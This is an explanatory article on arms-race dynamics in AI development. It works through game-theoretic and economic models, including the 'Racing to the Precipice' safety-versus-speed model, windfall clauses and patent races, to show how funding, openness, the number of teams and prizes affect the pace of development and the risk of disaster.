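# Arms-race dynamics in AI development: how funding, openness, the number of teams and prizes affect pace and safety

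## What makes AI development a race

An AI race is a competition to build advanced artificial intelligence in which competitors are rewarded for getting there before their rivals, so each has a reason to hurry. The competitors are mostly companies, some backed by governments. Hurrying can benefit the public by bringing useful products sooner. It becomes a safety problem when developers can save time by testing less or by releasing systems they do not yet understand, and when a failure would harm people who had no part in that choice.

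Governments, investors and charities can alter this competition by giving developers more money, pressing them to share more of their work, helping new developers enter, or changing what the winner gains. It isn't obvious how any of these changes would affect safety. For example, money pays for both safety research and faster development, and publishing a method can help outsiders find its faults but also help a trailing rival catch up.

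### When competition becomes a race

AI development is a race only if companies gain an advantage by being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a technological race as a competition in which the first company gets the largest reward, the second gets less, and the third less still. An early AI company can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce researchers and chips before its rivals. Companies may race indefinitely just to stay ahead. But being first is not always best, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The paper limits its argument to cases where the first-mover advantage is at least moderate.

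Some people expect a far larger reward from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive domain, because it might let its owner dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be enough, partly because rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project. They also define "race" more narrowly, as a competition driven mainly by the aim of reaching AGI first, whereas commercial rivalry is enough under the broader definition. In July 2025 they argued that no race of this narrower kind was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems (the most capable in existence) and researchers still moved between laboratories and countries.

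Rivals also have to be close enough to overtake each other. A company with a long lead can use some of it for testing, but one with a competitor just behind risks losing its place if it does the same. People respond to the gap they believe exists. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that perceived threats, more than test scores, determine how large a lead over China Americans think they need.

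Finally, teams must be able to gain speed by giving up safety. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that follows safety procedures spends resources on them and advances at speed 1, while a team that skips them saves those resources and advances faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. In a real laboratory, safety takes staff, computing power and time, and sometimes the company abandons a project because it cannot make it safe.

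Advocates of faster development reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and work with, so slower progress would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but argue that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it, and so do less safety work at every level of capability. They add that lawmaking and treaty negotiations do not speed up just because the models improve.

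### The competitors in late 2026

The leading US laboratories are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days in November. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The main Chinese developers are the large technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones. The research institute Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions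 are under threat* gives an estimate of up to nine. The gap in scores depends heavily on which tests are used. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, yet Tom's Hardware lists the best Chinese model at 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

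### Two teams, two kinds of problem

Suppose two teams, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back for safety. The table shows each team's gain, with A's first, under two views of the stakes. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who warn that only their ranking by size matters.

| What the teams do | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
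| A races, B holds back | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if team B holds back, team A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Both teams racing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

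In the coordination problem, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on B. If B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A is better off racing too. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both teams hold back and one in which both race. A team that distrusts its rival can end up in the second even though it would prefer that both hold back.

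The difference matters for policy. Askell and colleagues assume that a team holds back when it expects to gain more from doing so than from racing. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B holding back. In the coordination problem, A holds back if 5*p* is greater than 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above one-third. (The exact threshold means little, given the warning about the numbers.) In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* is high enough. Evidence that a rival is being careful can therefore solve a coordination problem, whereas a prisoner's dilemma needs a change in the payoffs, such as a fine for unsafe development. Repetition can also change the payoffs, because a team that expects to meet its rival again has reason to fear retaliation.

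The main disagreement is over which column describes AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the prisoner's dilemma to those who favour racing, and change three of its payoffs to get the coordination problem. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not dominate, and raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation has its own benefits. Someone who expects the winner to take everything would put racing alone above 5, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

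In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it were assured that its rival would not exploit a slowdown, whereas in a coordination problem it would slow down once it had that assurance. Even people close to the industry use these terms loosely. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, says that the laboratories see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not exploit it. If that assurance would be enough for them to slow down, they face a coordination problem.

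Both columns assume that the teams themselves lose when everyone races, which is not always true. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the safe option can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. Mutual racing therefore hurts the players only if the risk of a setback is above roughly 13 percent. Below that level, they do better if both race, and only people other than the players would have reason to object.

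Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of over 8,000 Volkswagen cars recalled in 2018 for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Studies of AI races often express danger as a hazard, the rate of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazard externality is the part of the risk from a team's speed that falls on others, which the team therefore ignores.

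Drug companies face the same temptation because they gain by reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the main reason they do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers penalize failures. These pressures look weaker in AI, where buyers can hardly judge how safe a system is and a disaster could cost more than any company could pay. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but note that most risk management was still voluntary.

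### Funding, openness, the number of teams and prizes

Funding is the money that teams can spend on researchers, data and computing power, whether it comes from investors, customers or the state. The number of teams is the number of projects competing for the same goal. A new team may bring new money, or it may take staff and chips from existing teams. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more teams is called fragmentation, and it doesn't necessarily have the same effect as adding a team with its own resources.

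"Prize" has two meanings in this literature. The first is the winner's reward, which the leading player receives when the race ends. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), another race experiment, uses the word this way. In the AI industry, this reward is profit, market position or strategic advantage. The second meaning is an inducement prize, which is money or honour that a sponsor offers for reaching a stated goal. The sponsor can attach conditions to it, including safety conditions. Nobody sets the terms of the winner's reward in this way, although taxes and regulation can shrink it.

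Openness covers at least five things. A team can publish papers that explain its methods, or the code that implements them. It can release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the model. It can tell rivals how much progress it has made. It can also show them how it tests its systems and what it does when a test goes badly.

Papers, code and weights pass on the ability to build or use a system, but so do other channels. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, because they learn from American models, proven ways of saving computing power and leaked ideas. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Knowing a rival's progress doesn't reveal its methods, but it helps a team judge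 whether it can slow down without falling behind. The coordination problem calls for knowledge of rivals' safety practices, which can make a team more confident that its rivals will match its restraint. A race discourages teams from sharing any of these five things, because secrecy protects a lead.

### Speed, safety investment and total risk

Changes in funding, openness, the number of teams or the prizes can affect when the technology arrives, how much each team invests in safety, and how likely a disaster is overall. These three outcomes don't necessarily change together.

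If two teams each have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster on the way to their goal, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is just under 10 percent. Suppose a funder then pays for four more teams and for better safety work in all six, which cuts each team's chance to 3 percent. Six teams will probably reach the goal sooner than two, but the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 17 percent, even though each team is safer.

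Total risk also depends on how long the race lasts. A hazard of 2 percent a year adds up to about 18 percent over ten years, and a hazard of 3 percent a year to about 14 percent over five, so a project that is more dangerous each year can carry less total risk if it finishes sooner. Measuring only safety spending, or only speed, is therefore not enough to determine total risk.

### Companies and states

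In a military arms race, states build weapons because their rivals do, and a weapon's value depends largely on what the other side has. AI companies also watch each other, but customers can leave them, courts can award damages against them and governments can regulate them. States have no comparable authority above them. Companies can also sign contracts that a court will enforce, although competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. A company in second place can still make a good profit, while a state may see second place as a threat to its security.

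Races between companies and races between states can overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies alone, races between state-supported companies, and races directly between states. State involvement can lead decision-makers to accept more risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. The use of "arms race" to describe the competition between the United States and China is disputed.

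### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody has yet observed a complete race to advanced AI, so *To regulate or not* uses a formal model. Such a model makes every assumption explicit and shows what follows from it, including unexpected results, but it cannot show that laboratories behave as assumed.

Experiments have people or language models play such a game and record their choices. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. Researchers can change one rule at a time and see whether behaviour changes, which is impossible with real companies. But the players know they are in a game, and their worst outcome is a payoff of zero.

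Other sciences and industries offer long records of how people behave when real careers and money are at stake. Askell and colleagues observe that self-regulation among US nuclear operators has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator backs it. Such comparisons are limited because haste can do much more harm in some fields than in others. A careless scientific result may mislead other researchers for some years, while a careless AI system could do irreversible harm.

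Events in the AI industry show directly what laboratories do when billions of dollars are at stake, but they are hard to interpret. Funding, the number of laboratories and the technology have all changed at once, and there is no second AI industry for comparison. The reasons companies give in public for speeding up or slowing down also may not be their real ones.

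## A simple model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a short mathematical model of the temptation to skip safety. Several later studies extend it. In the model, a few teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain ground by taking fewer precautions. As most people would expect, more teams usually make a disaster more likely, and so does more hostility between them. More surprisingly, the race also tends to be more dangerous when the teams know more about who is ahead.

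### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which represents how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

If the winning team's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safety level of 0.7 therefore means a 30 percent chance of disaster. The losing teams' safety levels make no difference because they never finish building their AIs.

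A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, point out that enmity can be high because the teams are bitter rivals or because losing would be very bad for them. Enmity therefore also measures the winner's reward. It is low in a market where second place still pays well, and close to 1 if the winner takes everything.

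The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. If *µ* is 1, the most capable team would score 0 if it chose complete safety, the same as a team with no capability that takes no precautions. If *µ* is 4, that team would score 3, enough to beat any team with capability below 3, even one that takes no precautions. Raising *µ* makes the race safer in every version of the model.

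### When no team knows its own capability

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium of this race, starting with the case where teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In 2013 they thought this was close to reality, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

All the teams are in the same position, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*, and the expected gain is ε*es*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

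In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one-half, and five teams each choose one-fifth. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous, but it gains as much from a small cut in safety as it would with two teams.

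### When each team knows only its own capability

Next, suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. Stronger teams can take more safety precautions and still win. A team with capability *x* wins if all *n* − 1 rivals are less capable, which happens with probability (*x*/*µ*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose that every team sets its safety at the same fraction, *k*, of its capability. Its score is then (1 − *k*)*x*, so the scores are closer together than the capabilities. By cutting its safety by ε, a team can overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *k*) higher than its own. This raises its chance of winning by (*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻²/*µ*ⁿ⁻¹ times ε/(1 − *k*). Winning rather than losing is worth *ekx*. The loss is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway, (*x*/*µ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the gain equal to the loss, most of the terms cancel and leave *ek*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*. Therefore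 *k* = 1/(*en* − *e* + 1), and

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, each team's safety is two-thirds of its capability. A team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6, and a team with 0.3 chooses 0.2.

### When everyone's capability is public

If all capabilities are public, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. Suppose the leader chooses a safety of *s*. The second team can win only if its own safety is below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore holds back as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which is the same as saying that *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety that keeps its rival from challenging it:

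*s* = Δ/*e*,

or complete safety if its margin is *e* or more. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.4, and a leader that is only 0.05 ahead chooses 0.1. If the top two teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions at all.

### How likely a disaster is

The overall risk is the winner's value of 1 − *s*, averaged over all the capabilities that chance might give the teams. The formula changes once *µ* is large enough for a team to reach complete safety.

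| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk if complete safety is out of reach | Risk if it is within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | 0 |
| Own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] |

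If two teams know only their own capability, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the winner's capability is two-thirds on average. Its safety is two-thirds of that, or four-ninths, so the risk is five-ninths, or 56 percent. The next table gives results for several races.

| *µ* | Enmity | Teams | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
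| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Nobody knows the value of *µ* or *e* for a real AI race, so these figures are not forecasts. They are more useful for comparing cases. Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every case with *µ* = 1, and lowers it most when there are two teams that have no information.

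### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In every row, the safest condition is the one in which teams don't know their own capabilities. Each team then has to choose one level of safety for all the positions it might be in. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the strong ones give up part of their advantage to be safer, which brings everyone's scores closer together. A team can then overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety, so every team is more tempted to make one. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team that cuts its safety by 0.1 can overtake a rival whose capability is 0.3 higher.

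When teams also learn about their rivals, the effect on risk is less predictable. If teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from a weak winner, which is possible only if every team is weak. If every team's capability is public, the danger comes from a close second, however strong the leader is. When *µ* is large, two teams are much more likely to be close together than all teams are to be weak, so public knowledge is riskier when *µ* is 4. When *µ* and enmity are both low, weak winners are common and a modest lead is enough for a fair amount of safety, so public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge (42 percent against 56 percent in the table). With an enmity of 1, the two risks are the same up to *µ* = 1, and above that public knowledge is riskier.

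Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more about their capabilities when *µ* and enmity are low, and keep this information private when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Laboratories today are closer to the public case than researchers were in 2013, because rankings of released models show roughly who is ahead, although unreleased models stay hidden.

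The result applies only to knowledge of capability. No team in the model can copy a rival's methods, so we can't use the result to judge whether publishing papers, code or weights would raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, which would make the race safer.

### When more teams lower the risk

Adding teams never lowers the risk if the teams know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own, or if they know every team's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capabilities, the effect depends on *µ*. With *µ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

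Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In the formulas, though, the threshold for taking risks also depends on the number of teams. With two teams, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5, but with five the threshold rises to 3 because competition is fiercer. The chance that the winner falls below the threshold therefore rises from 14 percent to 24 percent. But when the best of five teams falls below the threshold, it is usually not far below, so the average risk from such a winner drops from one in three to one in six, which is enough to lower the overall risk.

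Adding teams soon stops reducing the risk. At the same *µ* and enmity, the risk is lowest with four teams, at 3.1 percent, and rises to 12.5 percent with seven. Armstrong and colleagues see little practical use for the exception, because a policymaker who split up a team would also have to stop the new teams from knowing each other's capabilities. They recommend encouraging teams to merge instead.

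### What happens when the assumptions change

In the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) made their policy lessons conditional on the results holding in "more realistic models and analysis", but some of those results do not hold in general.

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. Their term "decisiveness" describes how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. By their formula, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62 percent of the time if decisiveness is 5, and 99 percent of the time if it is 50. They find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in decisive races. In their example, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two when decisiveness rises above about 6. When luck matters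 more, two evenly matched states gain little by cutting safety, so a close race is less dangerous. With public knowledge, some states also learn that they are too far behind for racing to be worthwhile. Still, the race is at least as safe when states don't know even their own capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, it had learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to its own 40. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, revealed that the race was close, which led the United States to speed up a delayed satellite project. These cases clarify the mechanism but are weak evidence for it, because they were chosen as illustrations and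 show states hurrying more than they show accidents.

Teams in the original model also choose their safety level only once. One commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected that a laboratory might become much more careful once its leaders believed their work was about to become dangerous. This is a good objection to the claim that teams are better off not knowing their own progress, because a team in the model learns from its capability only how likely it is to win, while a real laboratory may also learn how dangerous its system is. Rivals can also respond to each other over time, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that this can make it useful for firms to see quickly when a rival has stopped.

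The teams in this model differ only in capability, and they have the same enmity and lose equally from a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let some states mind a disaster less than others. In their model, a careful state takes fewer precautions against a reckless rival than against another careful one, so a single reckless team can make the others more dangerous too.

The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real laboratories test and release systems throughout a race, so losers can cause accidents too. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, and find that both sides become less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. For two teams with no information, *µ* = 1, an enmity of 1 and no luck, counting the winner's and loser's safety equally leads each team to halve its safety, and the risk rises from 50 to 75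 percent. The original model therefore probably understates the danger of a race with many active laboratories.

The trade-off between safety and speed is also fixed, so each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, from Modeling Cooperation, a research group that studies competition over AI, describes a related model in which this trade-off can change. A discovery that makes AI safer at a given level of performance can also encourage companies to build more capable and riskier systems, and competition can cancel out the whole safety gain. But better safety methods do reduce the risk when companies are already so close to the limit of performance that going further would cost too much.

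Finally, the model doesn't include funding. Chance sets each team's capability, and no team can buy more. If we treat a grant as extra capability, the public version gives a rough idea of what money might do. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety is 0.4. A grant that adds 0.1 to the leader's capability raises its safety to 0.6, while the same grant to the second team cuts the leader's safety to 0.2. If both teams get the grant, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. This leaves out money for safety research and new teams that enter because funding is available. Economic models such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) include budgets and market structure.

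### Promising to share the winnings

Since a race is safer when the winner has less to gain, teams could agree in advance to reduce the reward. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the Armstrong model.

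The winner donates a share, τ, of its winnings. The effect depends on how much the teams like the causes that receive the money. Let *d* be 0 if a team values the donation as highly as its own winnings, and 1 if it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster. A safe win is now worth 1 − τ*d* to the winner, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to *e*(1 − τ). The teams therefore behave as if their enmity were

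*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

Suppose *e* is 0.5, the winner donates half, and *d* is 0.2. The effective enmity is then about 0.28. If capabilities are public, a leader with a margin of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. If the winner donates everything, the effective enmity is zero and the leader chooses complete safety.

Companies may still gain from such a promise, because they avoid the disaster. Bova and colleagues consider two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5 that learn each other's capabilities only after deciding whether to sign. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23 percent and each team expects a payoff of 0.58. If both promise to donate everything, each gets 1 − *d* for certain, so signing is worthwhile if *d* is below about 0.4. Companies should be more willing to sign in more dangerous races. With five teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team expects only 0.03 without a clause,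 so almost any use of the money would be better. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so that no company could benefit without signing.

Companies can also sign after they know who is ahead, and then a smaller pledge may be enough. For the same leader with a margin of 0.2, if *d* is 0.5, complete safety requires a pledge of 75 percent. The leader's expected payoff still rises from 0.4 to 0.625, because it no longer risks a disaster.

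Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon a clause they had signed early. Their own formulas give some reason to doubt this, because a leader whose margin is at least *e* would choose complete safety anyway, so the clause only costs it money. In their two-team example, the leader has such a margin 56 percent of the time. Such a leader might also be hard to hold to its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with enormous profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, and they leave open how a clause would work across borders.

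## More firms, bigger budgets and a larger reward in economic models

Economists usually assume that a firm's chance of finishing first depends on how much it spends, a factor the Armstrong model leaves out. Their models can therefore show what might happen when firms get bigger budgets, new firms enter, or the winner gets a larger reward.

### Patent races

Economists have long studied races for patents, in which the first firm to make an invention takes the whole reward. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms working on the same invention. No firm knows when its research will succeed, but a firm that spends more has a higher chance of making the discovery per unit of time. As more firms compete, each one spends less, but the invention still arrives sooner on average because more firms are looking for it.

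Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed Loury's assumption about costs and found that each firm spends more when it has more rivals. Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start, while Lee and Wilde's pay a fixed cost at the start and then a running cost that stops as soon as any firm succeeds.

If a firm must commit its money in advance, an extra rival makes it more likely that the money will be wasted, so the firm risks less. If it pays as it goes, it stops paying once a rival succeeds. An extra rival also makes it less likely that the firm can work slowly and still win, so the firm has more reason to hurry.

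For example, suppose the reward is worth $1 billion, firms discount future money at 10 percent a year, and a firm that spends *x* billion dollars has a success rate of √*x* a year. The results below leave out the fixed cost in the second model.

| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Paying at the start: spending per firm | $123 million | $76 million |
| Paying at the start: average wait for the invention | 17 months | 9 months |
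| Paying as they go: spending per firm | $129 million a year | $200 million a year |
| Paying as they go: average wait for the invention | 17 months | 5 months |

AI laboratories have both kinds of cost. A laboratory that builds a data centre has to pay for it before anyone knows who will win, but it can cut spending on salaries and rented computing power if a rival wins. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether a new entrant will make the existing laboratories spend more or less. Both versions predict that the discovery will come earlier with another firm in the race. In both, firms also spend more than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores the damage its progress does to its rivals' chances.

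In these two models, a firm's success rate depends only on its current spending, so a firm that has worked on the problem for ten years is no closer to the answer than one that began yesterday. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) warns that results from such models don't carry over to other plausible kinds of research. If progress accumulates and luck matters little, firms compete hardest when they are level. A firm far enough behind gives up, and the leader can then carry on as if it had no rivals. When luck matters more, a lagging firm may stay in the race and even outspend the leader to catch up.

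The effect of extra funding depends on which firm gets it. A grant to a firm far behind might not affect the leader, while the same grant to a close rival could make both the rival and the leader hurry.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In a patent race, rushing wastes money but doesn't endanger anyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race to AGI in which rushing is also dangerous. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety slows it down but makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe.

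If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Speed brings AGI closer, and it also raises a firm's chance of winning at its rivals' expense. A firm with no rivals gets only the first benefit. The second grows with the number of rivals, which makes speed a better use of each firm's money. For example, if each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, one of two equal firms that becomes 10 percent faster improves its chance by about 5 percent, and one of five equal firms improves it by about 8 percent.

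The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which each firm can expect to lose rather than gain from the arrival of AGI. All the firms race even when the market is larger than this.

Here is an example of how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, and every firm loses 50 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. With two firms and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, each firm expects to gain 40 (half of 90, minus 5). With six firms and a 30 percent risk, each expects to lose about 3 (one-sixth of 70, minus 15). But a firm that drops out can't stop the other five. It would give up its chance of winning and still face an expected loss of 15, so it is better off staying in the race.

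Dziuda, one of the three economists, gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. The school's article suggests this could be why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation but keep building. A firm above the critical size would welcome a rule that slowed everyone down, but would not want to slow down alone. The behaviour fits the model but isn't strong evidence for it, because an executive who thinks AGI is dangerous in other people's hands and safer in their own might do the same.

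Giving every firm more money always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms is below the critical size. Above that size, it raises the risk. This is probably because more money brings the end of the race closer. If firms expect to gain from AGI, an earlier end makes their position in the race more valuable, so they have less need to win and can be more careful. If they expect to lose from AGI, an earlier end makes their position worse, so winning becomes more attractive by comparison.

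Nobody knows the critical number for real laboratories. It would depend on the size of the reward and the danger of the technology, the things people disagree about most. A laboratory whose leaders think a catastrophe is very unlikely will also act as though the market is below the critical size, even if it isn't.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances:

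- **Consolidation.** With fewer firms, less of the industry's money goes into speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. This agrees with the advice of Armstrong and colleagues that teams should merge, although a single owner of AGI would also have a great deal of power.
- **Limits on resources.** Restricting computing power lowers the risk when there are many firms. When there are few, it can take away money that they would have spent on safety.
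- **Commitments.** If one firm can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.
- **A cautious public project.** A government project that puts safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more careful. This depends on the project staying cautious. If officials start to worry about losing to another country, the government will have added one more racer.

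### Cheaper computing power

The effect of money may also depend on how much harder it gets to make AI safe as its performance improves. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A firm with better performance is more likely to win, and a disaster harms every firm. The two outputs are

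performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a safety of 4 means a good outcome is four times as likely as a disaster. *A* and *B* describe how productive a firm is at each kind of work, and *α* and *β* describe how quickly the results improve with more computing power. The most important number is *θ*. When it is high, each improvement in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe.

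If a firm doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(*α* − *βθ*), so it becomes safer if *θ* is below *α*/*β* and less safe if *θ* is above it. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the odds against a disaster are 4 to 1. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds improve to about 4.8 to 1. If *θ* is 1.5, they worsen to about 3.4 to 1, because the extra safety work doesn't keep up with the extra performance. The same threshold applies when identical firms race and choose how to divide their computing power. A lower price for computing power makes a disaster less likely if *θ* is below the threshold and more likely if it is above.

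We don't know which side of the threshold frontier AI is on. Jensen and colleagues point to an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), in which helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly with size. That is weak evidence about whether safety work will keep up in systems that could do much more harm.

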